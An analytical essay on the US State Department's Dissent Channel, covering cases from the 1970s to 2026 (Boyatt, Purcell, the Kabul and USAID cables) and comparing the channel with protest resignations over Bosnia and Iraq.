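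Trask's one partial success therefore came from the ordinary appeal. Having a dissent before the Secretary may have helped him get a serious hearing from Newsom, but nothing in the historians' account shows that it did. Trask was right about the delays. Officials had promised to print nine of the volumes by the end of 1980, but the first came out in 1981 and half of the last one in 1989.

### Gurman's thesis and Offenbach's objection

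Gurman believes the channel was best at containing dissent. She argued in The Foreign Service Journal that its failure to affect policy was also a success, because the channel quelled dissent inside the department in a way the public could support.

Her best evidence about motive is a remark by Macomber, who said that nobody had pushed harder than he had for the right to dissent, "But we want to keep it in the house." She also points to Rogers's reaction to the Dacca telegram. In Gurman's account, AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, reports that Rogers rang Kissinger and called the telegram miserable and inexcusable. He said it was bad enough that the diplomats had complained about policy, but they had also distributed the message so widely that it would probably leak. Kissinger worried in particular that it would get to Senator Ted Kennedy. Archer Blood, the head of the consulate,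 and many of his colleagues soon had new postings. That November, two and a half weeks after the first instructions went out, the New York Times suggested that the department had designed its procedure to curb leaks.

Offenbach finds the thesis convincing as an account of how presidents can use the channel to control opponents, but he objects to what it implies about Nixon. Gurman called her original article "The Other Plumbers Unit", after the team behind the Watergate burglary, but she does not explain Nixon's role in creating the channel and cites nothing from his presidential archives. Offenbach notes that her own evidence points more directly to Macomber.

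Haldeman's diary and the June telephone call strengthen this objection, because both show Nixon wanting punishments and neither mentions a new procedure. Rogers and Johnson were stalling him. It seems likely that the department's managers wanted the channel for their own reasons. If dissent stayed inside the department, it would not embarrass them in the newspapers, and Nixon would have fewer occasions to demand that they fire their staff. Gurman's thesis holds up fairly well as a description of what Macomber wanted, but less well as a description of a White House plan.

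Gurman's argument depends on the channel deflecting dissent that would otherwise have leaked, but neither she nor Bird compares the number of leaks before and after it was created. The low use in the early years makes a large effect on leaks less likely. The war was still dividing the department in 1972, and four or five messages cannot have relieved much frustration. The channel might still have discouraged leaks, however few people used it, by letting managers tell a leaker that there had been a proper place to complain.

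### What Bird found in 1984

Bird spent six months interviewing officials about the channel and described more than 20 of its classified messages. He reported a total of 123 messages by November 1984, including only five in 1983 and three in 1984. His count covers only 13 years, though later writers often repeat it as the total for the channel's first four decades. According to a summary in The Foreign Service Journal, the first 200 messages had arrived by 1991.

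The channel's busiest year was 1977, the first of Jimmy Carter's presidency. Bird counted 28 messages that year, The Foreign Service Journal gives 30, and Berndt and Holzer, working from the department's files, give 33. Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, filed as many as a dozen dissents that year, which would be more than a third of the total on any count.

Even without Purcell's messages, officers used the channel much more under Carter. The Foreign Service Journal reports 75 messages during his four years and 84 during the 12 years of Reagan and Bush that followed. Without Purcell's dozen, the average is about 16 a year under Carter, against 7 under Reagan and Bush. This is hard to reconcile with Coser's theory, under which people should need a safety valve most when they cannot speak openly. Bird's interviewees agreed that the Carter administration had encouraged dissent,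 or at least had not stigmatised it, and many officers told him that they were afraid to use the channel under Reagan. The number of messages may reflect how safe officers felt more than how much they disagreed.

Only two of the messages Bird described changed anything. In one, an officer in Panama said the Pan American Highway was so dangerous for American travellers that it needed warning signs, and the signs were put up. The request was inexpensive and probably offended no one. Such requests may not have been unusual, since about 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general topics such as housing allowances.

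The other success involved a real disagreement. Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary in charge of United Nations policy, had ordered American delegations to oppose every proposal for new spending by any UN organisation. An officer in Geneva pointed out that this would force the United States to vote against a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, even though the Reagan administration would have welcomed the study. The officer wanted each delegation to decide for itself.

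Newell objected strongly, but Elliott Abrams, another assistant secretary, supported the dissent. The dispute went twice to the under secretary for political affairs and the deputy secretary. They kept Newell's rule but added one exception that let the ambassador to the UN instruct a delegation to vote for new spending. The officer had asked for more, but the message was decision-relevant because it changed the terms of the policy.

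A third dissent came close to reversing a decision. Under Carter, a group of junior officers at the American mission to the UN objected to voting to let the Khmer Rouge, who had killed a large part of Cambodia's population, keep the country's seat. Donald McHenry, who later became ambassador there, disagreed with them but thought their argument deserved a serious debate, and he helped them redraft it. It persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to change his mind, but the department's East Asia officials pressed him hard until he returned to his original position. They argued that unseating the Khmer Rouge would reward Vietnam for invading Cambodia and alienate friendly governments in South-East Asia.

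The objection did not change the vote, but it was more than a ritual. A Secretary read what junior officers had written and agreed with it for a time. He then gave way to other arguments, including one that Bird's source, a diplomat, thought was correct.

In both the Geneva and the Khmer Rouge cases, the dissenters had help from someone senior. Abrams could argue with Newell as an equal, and McHenry knew how to write for Vance. Without such help, a message could easily go no further than Policy Planning's reply. In 1975 Samuel Peale, a diplomat in the United Arab Emirates, learned that Washington was renewing full relations with Sudan, where an American ambassador and his deputy had been murdered three years earlier. Peale had worked with the deputy. Peale's ambassador sent his protest through the Dissent Channel because it seemed inappropriate for ordinary cables, and later called the reply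 "typically mealy-mouthed".

Another message, from an officer at a consulate in Poland, warned that martial law was about to begin. The department had not replied by the time the Polish government imposed martial law, and never did. An official familiar with the case asked Bird whether the department was supposed to pat the man on the back for being right.

### Boyatt and Cyprus

Thomas Boyatt's 1974 message on Cyprus is one of the best-known dissents of the period. Kissinger ignored warnings that Boyatt gave outside this message, though writers often describe the message itself as the ignored warning.

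Boyatt was the State Department's director for Cyprus. From early 1974, he recalled in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *On Dissent in Foreign Policy* (2023), he argued through regular channels that Greek army intelligence was planning to overthrow the island's president, Archbishop Makarios, and that Turkey would invade if Makarios fell. He wanted Washington to press the military government in Athens as hard as possible to call off the plot. Greek forces overthrew Makarios on 15 July, and the Turkish army then invaded and took the northern third of the island.

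Boyatt filed his dissent memorandum in August, after the coup. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he criticised Washington for failing to warn off the Greek junta beforehand and for failing to press it afterwards to remove the man it had installed. He also attacked the policy of partition, which he expected to lead to more violence. So the Dissent Channel could not have prevented the coup, and the failure that mattered most was in the ordinary reporting that defenders of the channel rightly call the main place for disagreement. (Bird's account differs here. He has Boyatt protesting against an interventionist policy, where Gurman and Boyatt himself describe a passive one.)

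Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, removed Boyatt from the Cyprus desk almost at once. Bird reports that the department took five months to answer the memorandum, and then only acknowledged receiving it.

In 1975 a House committee under Otis Pike, a Democrat from New York, subpoenaed the memorandum. Kissinger refused to hand it over. He wrote to the committee that the channel let officials who disagreed with policy reach the highest levels of the department, and that they would give honest advice only if it stayed private. He also recalled the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies had used diplomats' reports to accuse them of serving communism.

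Kissinger first offered a summary, then offered to include Boyatt's full text in a longer document, mixed with paragraphs from other dissents and without authors' names. Pike said that by this reasoning a dictionary would also comply with the subpoena. He wanted to know whether an opinion came from the ambassador or the doorman. But the committee voted 8 to 5 to accept Kissinger's offer.

In this case there is good evidence that the channel gave Kissinger cover. He used its existence to present himself as open to dissent, and its secrecy to withhold a document that criticised him. His general argument, that dissenters needed protection, had some merit because McCarthy's attacks had ruined careers. But it was a poor argument here because Boyatt, the man he said he was protecting, did not want protection. When Boyatt heard that Kissinger was withholding the memorandum to save him from retribution,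 he shouted an obscenity. He thought any retribution would come from the State Department.

Boyatt's career recovered, though the anti-reprisal rules seem to have had little to do with it. The head of personnel placed him on a year-long course for senior officers, which Boyatt later described as "laundering" him for future use. Lawrence Eagleburger, who had told him to refuse to testify, then helped him become the second-ranking diplomat in Chile. Boyatt later served as ambassador to Upper Volta and Colombia. Almost 30 years after the crisis, Kissinger told retired diplomats at a lunch that the memorandum had been prescient and had deserved more attention.

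### Purcell and the penalty for filing

Purcell was less fortunate and ran into trouble with two ambassadors in Canberra. In July 1976 he told the embassy that the new conservative government was handling industrial relations badly and that communists did not control the Australian trade unions. His colleagues disagreed. When he submitted his annual labour report in January 1977, Ambassador James Hargrove held it for more than a month, then sent it to Washington with a note calling it tendentious and partly wrong. The embassy also wrote a rival report, which was unusual.

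After that Purcell used the Dissent Channel to get his reports to Washington. That spring he received the lowest performance rating of his career, and he filed another dissent protesting it. Hargrove's successor, Philip Alston, asked for his transfer and, according to Purcell, told him he had little chance of winning a fight with an ambassador. Purcell took early retirement at the end of 1977.

The Foreign Service Grievance Board ruled in his favour in November 1978. It found that he had used the channel properly and that the embassy had penalised him for it, and ordered the poor ratings removed from his file. But it would not reprimand the ambassadors, explaining that both were political appointees and had no personnel folders in which to put a reprimand.

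The case shows a weakness in the protection for dissenters. Purcell's dissents served the channel's purpose by carrying views past an embassy that would not forward them. But the same embassy wrote his evaluations, and he won only after he had left. Even the 1998 rules, which in rare cases allowed criminal penalties for reprisals, could not easily stop an ambassador from marking down an officer's judgement without mentioning the dissent.

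Bird found others who had suffered. Tex Harris reported on human rights abuses in Argentina in 1977, antagonised his ambassador and turned to the channel. He received very poor ratings and by 1984 had not been promoted since. That year the diplomats' association gave him an award for courage. The Grievance Board handled at least two more cases of interference with the channel in 1979 and 1980.

### The argument over the decline

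By 1984 members of the Open Forum were openly unhappy. John Reinertson, its chairman until that summer, thought that Policy Planning had written an inadequate reply to a dissent on economic sanctions against Poland. He complained straight to the Secretary in a memorandum that Policy Planning's director had not seen beforehand. The director's assistant told Bird that Reinertson had wrongly treated his job as adversarial.

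The Forum was supposed to monitor the channel. An informal committee within it, which called itself the Sages' Group, drafted 17 proposals and complained that many colleagues saw the channel as a management tool for "letting the system vent bottled-up pressures" without any real effect on policy.

The Sages overstated their case when they claimed that neither the Secretary nor the under secretary ever saw the messages, since the Geneva dispute had reached the under secretary twice. They wanted both officials to promise to read every dissent and direct the reply themselves. They also wanted to move the Open Forum out of Policy Planning, give it its own budget and print dissents in its classified journal. By 1998 the rules required copies for both officials, but Policy Planning still ran the channel and circulation remained narrow.

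When the Forum discussed the proposals in June 1984, Policy Planning's new director praised how well the channel was working. Secretary of State George Shultz arrived late and spoke briefly about the need to keep dissents out of the press, as Kissinger had done in 1973.

Alfred Atherton, the director general of the Foreign Service, gave Bird the official reply. He wrote that the fall in the number of dissent cables might be a sign of success, because officials could get alternative views into the option papers that Washington prepared for policymakers. He thought it was a mistake to judge debate in the department by counting the cables.

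Atherton was right that the count is a poor measure, as the Purcell year alone shows. His explanation of the decline is less convincing. If people filed fewer dissents because ordinary debate had improved, debate must have been worse under Carter, and nobody Bird quotes thought so. Michael Armacost, the under secretary for political affairs, said he could not tell whether the decline came from orthodoxy or from "fear of the consequences". Officers abroad also had little part in writing option papers. One veteran country desk officer admitted to Bird that he did not read embassy cables when busy, and said that policy was influenced instead by memos from inside the department with a yes or no box for the policymaker to tick.

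Some diplomats did tell Bird that they could always get their views to Washington without the channel. Some of their methods differed from those Atherton had in mind. One diplomat, whose superior had blocked a cable, sent the text to the ambassador as an information memo, correctly expecting him to order it sent under his own name. Another knew of officers who had threatened to tell an ambassador's wife about his interest in a young secretary.

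Berndt and Holzer's 2023 defence is broader than Atherton's. They call the channel a success, citing its longevity and continued use, the foreign policy community's commitment to it, and its wide influence on the policy process. Longevity is weak evidence, since a channel that only absorbed dissent would also last. They offer stronger evidence when they write that Secretaries and other senior officials asked some dissenters to meet them, and that in the early years dissenters sometimes got to discuss their ideas at other meetings inside the department. Such meetings would suggest that the channel did more than absorb dissent, but Berndt and Holzer name no examples from the period.

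Berndt and Holzer also praise the early messages as prescient. One, from 1978, argued that the Mobutu regime in Zaire was beyond reform and that the United States should either work with Belgium and France to remove Mobutu or cut back its presence. Another, from 1982, urged Washington not to recognise General Ríos Montt as president of Guatemala until he set a date for elections. Both messages are serious analysis, but Berndt and Holzer do not report that either one changed American policy, which fits critics' claim that the channel produced good analysis that had no effect.

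For a long time outsiders could not check either side's claims. The National Security Archive (2017), a research institute that collects government records, said in a lawsuit that it had requested the messages in 1997 and that the department had withheld about 530 documents in full. In 2016 Congress ended the exemption the department had relied on for records more than 25 years old, and the department released many of the early messages and replies in 2018. Comparing each document with what the government did next would give better evidence than Bird's interviews or the department's general assurances.

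Boyatt became one of the channel's defenders. He has said it "helps to defuse the inevitable tensions" over policy, which is close to Coser's description of a safety valve, except that Boyatt meant it as praise. He also thinks the channel made senior officers more willing to debate. As an ambassador, he went further than the rules required and routinely approved cables he disagreed with, adding a paragraph to explain his disagreement. Phil Kaplan, a senior official in Policy Planning, told Bird that this was wrong because an embassy's report carries the ambassador's name and can contain only one view.

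## Two cables through the same channel: Kabul in 2021 and USAID in 2025

In July 2021, diplomats at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to write to Secretary of State Antony Blinken about the coming withdrawal from Afghanistan. Blinken read their message and answered it. In March 2025, under much the same rules, more than 700 officials signed a message through the channel asking his successor, Marco Rubio, to stop taking apart USAID, the agency that ran most American foreign aid. One of the officers later honoured for that message said Rubio had publicly denied that the message existed.

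### What the Kabul embassy asked for

On 8 July 2021 President Joe Biden said that the American military mission in Afghanistan would end on 31 August. The Taliban were already taking district after district. On 13 July, 23 American staff at the Kabul embassy sent a cable through the State Department's dissent channel. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story five weeks later, reported that the signers expected rapid Taliban gains and a collapse of the Afghan forces soon after the deadline. They wanted the department to register the Afghans who qualified for evacuation, start flying them out by 1 August and condemn Taliban atrocities more strongly.

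The American Conservative's *Blinken’s Breach of Faith* gives a somewhat different account, in which the signers recommended an earlier withdrawal date than the one Biden chose. That account is second-hand and may confuse the withdrawal date with the date for the flights. The article adds that the embassy's senior managers did not fully share the signers' concerns. If so, the signers, like Arthur Purcell in Canberra, needed the channel to get a view past their own superiors.

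Kabul fell on 15 August. The signers were right about the danger, but the collapse came at least two weeks earlier than they expected.

That September, Blinken told a House hearing that he had read the message and replied. He also told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, "I factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). In October he told staff at the department's training institute that he was reading and answering every dissent.

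The cable cannot have caused the decision to fly out Afghans who had worked with the Americans, because Biden had promised on 8 July, five days before the cable, that such flights would begin that month. The White House announced the airlift, Operation Allies Refuge, on 14 July, the day after the cable. The first flight landed in Virginia on 30 July, just inside the signers' deadline.

The cable may still have led Blinken to add flights, or to send more staff to process visas, in the month before the city fell. Any such effect was small, since only about 2,000 Afghans had left under the programme when the Taliban arrived. The fall of the city caused the emergency airlift that followed, in which more than 120,000 people left.

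Blinken's claim that he listened is unproven, because he had an obvious reason to make it and named no action in the sentence he gave the senators. Still, the objection was more than a ritual. The signers asked him to prepare faster for the withdrawal, not to cancel it. Biden had settled the withdrawal months earlier, but Blinken had the authority to do much of what they asked.

### Who the secrecy protected

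In 2023 Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded the cable for his investigation of the withdrawal. When Blinken resisted, McCaul threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress. Blinken eventually agreed to let committee members read the text with the signers' names removed.

Defenders of secrecy thought even this went too far. The State Department had long maintained that releasing dissents would make staff less willing to write them. The American Conservative's writer called Blinken's decision a breach of faith with people who had never expected Congress to see their opinions. In the writer's account, promotions and postings at the department depend largely on an officer's reputation among colleagues, and those colleagues know who signed a dissent.

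That description is plausible, but it weakens the case for keeping the text from Congress. If an officer's managers already know who signed, hiding the message from a committee in Washington does little to protect the officer's career. It mainly protects signers from politicians. Henry Kissinger made that argument in 1975, citing Joseph McCarthy's attacks on diplomats, but removing the names addresses much of that concern.

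Two former diplomats debated in the online journal Just Security whether Congress should get the cable. Dan Fried opposed release and expected the administration's reviews and testimony to give Congress at least as good a picture. The other, who had helped organise three evacuations and had strongly supported leaving Afghanistan, replied in *The State Department Should Provide Congress the Dissent Channel Cable*. He pointed out that the White House had just published a summary of its review, which he found absurdly cheerful.

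He also thought disclosure would improve the channel. He argued that people who risk their careers to dissent want leaders to take them seriously, and that leaders have more reason to do so if Congress may one day see what they dismissed. If the department had good grounds for rejecting a dissent, it could present those grounds. He would have removed the leaders' names as well as the signers', because he was looking for failures of procedure, not individuals to blame.

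His argument seems better for a case like Kabul, where the decision was in the past and people had died. But he did not discuss the risk that an official who expects Congress to read a reply may write it for Congress, giving the signers a careful defence of the policy when they wanted a frank answer.

The dispute also bears on the claim that dissent channels give a principal cover. Blinken got some cover, because he could tell senators that he valued the channel and had used what he learned from it. But the cable also led to a threat of contempt two years later, so on balance it probably did him more harm than good. If someone hadn't told the press about the cable in August 2021, McCaul might never have known to demand it.

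### The cable against dismantling USAID

President Donald Trump froze almost all foreign aid on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and his adviser Elon Musk led the effort to close USAID. By early March the administration had moved the agency out of its headquarters, put thousands of its staff on leave and ended about 10,000 contracts and awards. It also put on leave a senior official who had written memos warning that millions of lives were at risk because programmes meant to be exempt from the freeze were still not getting money.

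On 5 March, reporters obtained a dissent cable addressed to Rubio. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reported more than 700 signatures, many from USAID staff and others from diplomats and civil servants in Washington and abroad. Some signed anonymously. The organisers were still collecting signatures that morning, and the Cambodia letter was also still gathering them when it leaked in 1970. Humeyra Pamuk of Reuters initially reported that the organisers were expected to file the cable in the Dissent Channel. A later version of the story, carried in NDTV's *US Diplomats Join Letter To Marco Rubio To Protest Dismantling Of USAID*, said that they had.

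The signers wanted Rubio to stop dismantling the agency, restore foreign assistance, restart vital programmes and halt the mass layoffs. They also asked that future decisions about staff respect the legal protections for federal employees. They argued mostly from American interests, saying that the cuts left gaps for hostile powers to fill and endangered American diplomats and troops overseas. They also said that the freeze had already done irreparable harm to millions of people who depended on aid, and complained of a "smear campaign" against USAID, without naming Musk.

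Rubio granted none of these demands. In June, as Common Dreams reported, the State Department told its missions that it was abolishing every USAID position overseas.

Policy Planning had to reply to the signers within 30 to 60 days, but no reply has become public. Even a reply sent on time would not have arrived before April. The administration had cancelled most of the agency's awards within a few weeks, so the procedure was too slow to save them.

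The evidence for Rubio's denial comes from Andrea Capellán, a USAID contracting officer in Mexico and one of the ten officers whom AFSA, the diplomats' association, honoured for the cable. She told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the award meant a great deal to the group because the Secretary had publicly denied that the cable existed. Her remark does not quote him or say when he made the denial. The organisers had apparently not yet filed the message on the morning of 5 March, so a denial then could have been true. A denial after they filed it would have been false, though Rubio might not have known that if nobody had told him about the message, which the channel's rules required his staff to send him.

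### Inquiries or nothing

AFSA gave the ten officers its Rivkin Award, a prize for constructive dissent, in October 2025. In its citation, AFSA credited the cable with starting essential discussions inside the government, increasing scrutiny of the decision to dismantle USAID and prompting congressional inquiries. Eric Burkett, another of the ten, was at the embassy in Kyiv when the group sent the cable. He was proud to have signed it, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

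Burkett's assessment fits the evidence better, though the citation could also be right, since an inquiry can begin and achieve nothing. The citation does not identify an inquiry that the cable prompted, and members of Congress were protesting before anyone reported the cable. On 27 February, Shaheen and Schatz (2025), the senior Democrats on two Senate panels that deal with foreign aid, wrote to Rubio that he had broken the law by firing or putting on leave virtually all of USAID's staff and ending more than 90 per cent of its awards. In July, Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee published another letter, in which Gregory Meeks, their senior member, demanded answers. The cable may have given these members another argument, but they did not need it to know what was happening.

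The Democrats also had much less power over Rubio than McCaul had over Blinken. McCaul chaired a committee in a House his party controlled, so he could issue subpoenas and schedule a contempt vote. In 2025 Republicans held both chambers, and the Democrats could do little except write letters.

A lawsuit achieved more, at least in money, than the cable, whose 700 signers could only make a request. On the morning the cable became public, the Supreme Court left in place a lower court's order that the administration pay roughly $2 billion for work that aid contractors had already done. The ruling did not immediately affect future payments.

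### What depends on the reader

Because the messages differed as much as the secretaries did, the two cases are only weak evidence that the channel works when the Secretary is willing to read dissent and fails when he is not. The Kabul signers were a small group who wrote in confidence and wanted Blinken to carry out a settled policy more urgently. The USAID signers wanted Rubio to abandon a policy that the president strongly supported and had largely carried out. Blinken might well have rejected a cable that asked him to keep the troops in Afghanistan, and Rubio might have listened to a private request to spare one malaria programme.

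Even so, the comparison shows a weakness in the rules. They require Policy Planning to circulate and answer a dissent, but if the Secretary would rather not answer, the people who should insist on a reply work for him.

A Secretary who is willing to listen does not always need the channel, because he can learn of disagreement by asking in meetings. The channel helps most when he would listen but someone between him and the objectors will not pass the message on, which seems to have been roughly the situation in Kabul. When the Secretary is unwilling to listen, a dissent cable is useful mainly as a public protest, because an on-the-record objection by several hundred officials is newsworthy.

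Organisers who want publicity can make a dissent cable harder to ignore by gathering more signatures. But as the diplomat in Just Security noted, circulating a draft for signatures all but guarantees a leak, as happened with the 2016 memo on Syria and the 2017 cable against Trump's travel ban. A leak turns confidential advice into a public attack, which a Secretary can treat as disloyalty. According to an opinion column published by AFSA, people who wanted to reshape the Foreign Service cited the dissent cables that leaked in Trump's first term as proof that too many diplomats were disloyal.

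The leak of the USAID cable made the dissent a public protest as well, which also counts against the idea that a channel keeps objections out of the newspapers. The leak is weaker evidence about officials who expect to stay in government for another 20 years, because many of the signers worked for an agency that was about to disappear and so had less to lose.

### The channel in late 2026

The Dissent Channel still exists on paper. In April 2026 the State Department revised *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter on embassies in its manual, but the paragraph that mentions the channel dates from 2006, so it shows only that nobody has deleted it. The department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), a set of rules on speaking in public, is better evidence because in September 2026 the department revised the section that refers to its "internal dissent channel".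 Neither text shows whether anyone still reads or answers the messages.

No count of Dissent Channel messages for 2025 or 2026 is public. In 2023 The American Conservative put the usual number at five to ten a year. A newer count would be a poor measure of how many people objected, because the USAID cable counts as one message even though it had 700 signatures.

The September rules also set out reviews for published writing, which a diplomat avoids by filing a dissent instead. A supervisor and a public affairs officer must first review any article about current foreign policy, even one the diplomat writes as a private citizen. The department's press bureau then has 15 working days to review it, or 30 for a book and two for a social media post. In rare cases the bureau can forbid publication, and its approval does not protect the author from discipline afterwards.

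The promotion rules, by contrast, may discourage people from filing. In July 2025 the department replaced the diversity and inclusion criterion for tenure and promotion with one on "fidelity". Boards will apply it until 2028, according to Fedweek's *‘Fidelity’ to Current Policies Now Part of Foreign Service Evaluations*. The criterion covers "protecting and promoting executive power", carrying out policy zealously, and aligning oneself and one's team with the government's latest goals "quickly and completely". Employees told Defense One (2025) that they feared this would rule out constructive dissent. A senior official told Fox News it was "unbelievable" that fidelity had not already been a criterion.

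If the criterion covers only conduct, it is compatible with the channel, since an officer can object to a decision and then carry it out zealously. But a board could read "completely" to cover opinions as well, and an officer who had just told the Secretary that his policy was wrong would then not meet the criterion.

Despite the anti-reprisal rule, a low mark for fidelity could now be used to punish a dissenter, as poor ratings were used against Purcell. In January 2026 AFSA objected to a new evaluation form, complaining in *State Department's New Evaluation System Further Erodes Merit-based Promotions* (2026) of vague and poorly defined criteria. Such criteria would make a reprisal harder to prove.

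A poor rating may also do more damage to a career than it used to. Foreign Service officers must be promoted within set periods or leave, and in August 2026 the department downgraded about 200 senior positions overseas. In *Rubio Puts Merit Over Seniority in Foreign Service Shake-Up* (McKinnon, 2026), an official said the aim was to replace an expectation of promotion with a system based on merit. In October news organisations reported that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted in the last three presidential elections, but the department denied it.

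Nobody has shown that the fidelity criterion has stopped a particular officer from filing a dissent, but there is some evidence of a more general fear. AFSA surveyed its serving members in August and September 2026, and 1,061 replied. According to *America's Diplomats* (The Steady State and Cekuta, 2026), 71 per cent of them worried that someone was monitoring their activities or communications, though AFSA cautioned that this does not prove that monitoring took place. People with grievances may also have been more likely to answer.

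In AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some respondents described pressure to make their reports from abroad fit Washington's political views and said that unwelcome news went unreported. Officers who are afraid to put bad news in a routine cable are unlikely to sign a message telling the Secretary that he is wrong. The dissent channel may therefore not receive any disagreements that ordinary reporting now leaves out, even though Berndt and Holzer regard it as a last resort. Fear may also have kept officers from dissenting under Reagan, when use of the channel fell.

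## Officials who resigned or objected in public

Critics who say dissent channels deflect people assume that officials without a channel would be more likely to resign or go to the newspapers, and that this would achieve more. *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, provides the most systematic evidence on resigners. It studies senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970, before the State Department had a channel, and compares them with their British counterparts.

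### What resigners lose

Weisband and Franck counted a resignation as a protest if the official publicly criticised the government between six months before leaving and two years after. The criticism had to be "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". They counted all other resignations as quiet. Shapiro (1976) reports their main figures in a *Book Review* for the Osgoode Hall Law Journal.

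| | Left in protest | Left quietly |
|---|---|---|
| US: share of all resigners | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| US: later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| US: returned to government in any post | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Britain: share of all resigners | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Britain: later regained an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Only 34 of the American resignations involved a public protest, according to The Intercept (2017), and only one of those officials ever returned to the same level. If they had returned at the same one-in-five rate as officials who resigned quietly, about seven would have done so. Chance alone would produce one or none about once in 200 times, so the gap is probably real.

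The figures don't show that protesting kept protesters out of government, though. Shapiro pointed out that a protester might have stayed out because another party took power, or because the experience had put him off government. The definition also produces odd results. Thomas Jefferson would count as a quiet resigner because he left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking him in public, yet he went on to lead the opposition party and defeat the policies he disliked.

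Anthony Lake quit Henry Kissinger's staff over the invasion of Cambodia in 1970 and did not publicise his reasons. Seven years later he returned to government as director of Policy Planning, and in that post he rejected David Trask's dissent message.

Weisband and Franck, like Thomson, explained the British figures by the seat in Parliament that a minister keeps after resigning. They wanted a constitutional amendment that would fill the American cabinet with sitting members of Congress. Shapiro thought the comparison almost meaningless, because rebel ministers in Britain do some of the work of checking the government that Congress does in America. He also noted that quiet resigners did twice as well in Britain as in America, which suggests that the seat matters more than any British fondness for protest. A British career diplomat has no seat in Parliament and probably faces odds closer to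 the American ones.

The 8.7 per cent figure is the most useful one for judging the deflection claim, because it means that more than nine in ten American resigners were already leaving without speaking out before the State Department had a Dissent Channel. Time's review of the book, *Resignation in Protest*, compared them to guests too polite to admit that the party was bad. The channel can't have created that habit. It could have made public protest rarer still, but few senior officials were protesting publicly to begin with.

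Weisband and Franck believed that every protest resignation does the public some good, even when the protester is wrong and the policy survives, because people learn what their government is doing. Shapiro replied that someone who has just resigned wants vindication and may give a slanted account. His example was Elliot Richardson, the attorney general who resigned in October 1973 when President Nixon ordered him to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Few people knew that Richardson had spent the previous week helping the White House press Cox to accept limits on his access to Nixon's tapes.

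Richardson's resignation is the clearest American case of a departure that changed events. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused to fire Cox and lost his job. The two departures helped force Nixon to give up the tapes and accept a new special prosecutor, and they helped start the House's impeachment inquiry. But the investigation also depended on an official who stayed. Robert Bork, who fired Cox, kept the prosecution team together and appointed Cox's successor.

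A threat to resign can change a policy if it comes from someone senior. In December 1985, when the Reagan administration planned lie detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information, Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters he would leave the minute anyone in the government told him he wasn't trusted. The White House quickly backed down, according to Brown University. Most people who write dissent messages are far more junior, and a president can easily replace them.

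### Bosnia

In the early 1990s the United States stood aside while Serbian forces seized large parts of Bosnia and drove out or killed many of its Muslims. Some diplomats objected through the State Department's Dissent Channel in 1992. Others argued inside the department for a different policy and won the American Foreign Service Association's award for constructive dissent in 1994. One of the winners, Eric Rubin, stayed in the Foreign Service, became an ambassador and later led the association, as The Foreign Service Journal's *Constructive Dissent Today* (2024) records.

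Four State Department officials in their thirties resigned in 1992 and 1993. George Kenney, the deputy chief of Yugoslav affairs, resigned first, in 1992. He wrote the first drafts of the department's position papers and had watched successive superiors weaken his language. His resignation letter was front-page news. Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker followed in 1993. In The Intercept's account, all four talk at length about why they left, but none mentions the Dissent Channel. Kenney and Harris had both tried to change the policy before they quit, but they describe doing so through ordinary office argument.

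Harris remembered a lecturer on the department's training course for new diplomats describing an officer who resigned on principle, could not find work and ended up pumping gas in northern Virginia. The story may not have been true, but it suggests that a dissent channel was only one of the things keeping unhappy diplomats in their jobs, and perhaps a minor one.

The resignations got far more attention than the four men expected. Harris gave long television interviews, went to work for Frank McCloskey, a congressman and leading voice on Bosnia, and then founded an advocacy group with Walker. But the policy did not change. When Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, he ordered a policy review. Few of his appointees had started work, so career officials who had helped design the old policy did most of the reviewing. By Western's account, they told the White House that it could not do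 much.

That review also weakens the claim that the 1992 message helped lead to the Dayton accords, which ended the war in late 1995. This is the best-known success story about the Dissent Channel, and the Congressional Research Service treated it as an apparent exception to the channel's poor record. In the three years between the message and the accords, a new president took office, Bosnian Serb forces massacred thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica, Croatia's army drove back the Serbs and NATO bombed them. Anyone who credits the message has to explain why it influenced policymakers in 1995 but not the officials who reviewed the policy within months of its arrival. It may have prolonged the debate inside the department, but nobody seems to have named a decision that it changed. The same is true of the resignations, although Harris and Walker at least spent the intervening years lobbying.

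Officials could also reach the public without resigning, by leaking. In January 1993 Western wrote a classified assessment that Serbian forces were running 135 prison camps, and within about a day it was in The New York Times. He had not leaked it and said he would not have felt comfortable doing so, but he was glad that someone had. Weisband and Franck argued in 1975 that leaks were multiplying partly because officials found it so hard to protest openly. If so, a channel that discourages resignations might lead to more leaks rather than more silence, and anyone who counted only resignations would mistake the leaking for silence.

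By 2017 the four men mostly advised unhappy officials to stay. Kenney thought nobody would listen any more to a mid-level official who resigned, and recommended throwing "sand in the gears". Officials who follow his advice avoid the effectiveness trap, in which they go along with a policy now to keep their influence for later, but they do so by obstructing policy in secret. Doing that seems much harder to defend than filing a dissent or resigning, which leave the decision with the elected government.

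### Iraq

The three diplomats who resigned over the invasion of Iraq in 2003 all used the Dissent Channel. Ann Wright, a senior diplomat at the embassy in Mongolia, sent a message opposing the war early that year and resigned in March as it began. Brady Kiesling, the political counsellor in Athens, had already decided to resign when he used the channel. He sent his resignation letter both through it and to The New York Times, according to a Foreign Policy In Focus review of Hannah Gurman's book on diplomatic dissent. John H. Brown also filed a message, though it is less clear how long before he resigned.

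Alexander Peaslee had used the channel to announce his departure before Kiesling did. In July 1972, months after the department formally created the channel, Peaslee wrote in a dissent message that he was retiring at 50, after 29 years of government service, partly because of the My Lai massacre and other atrocities in Vietnam.

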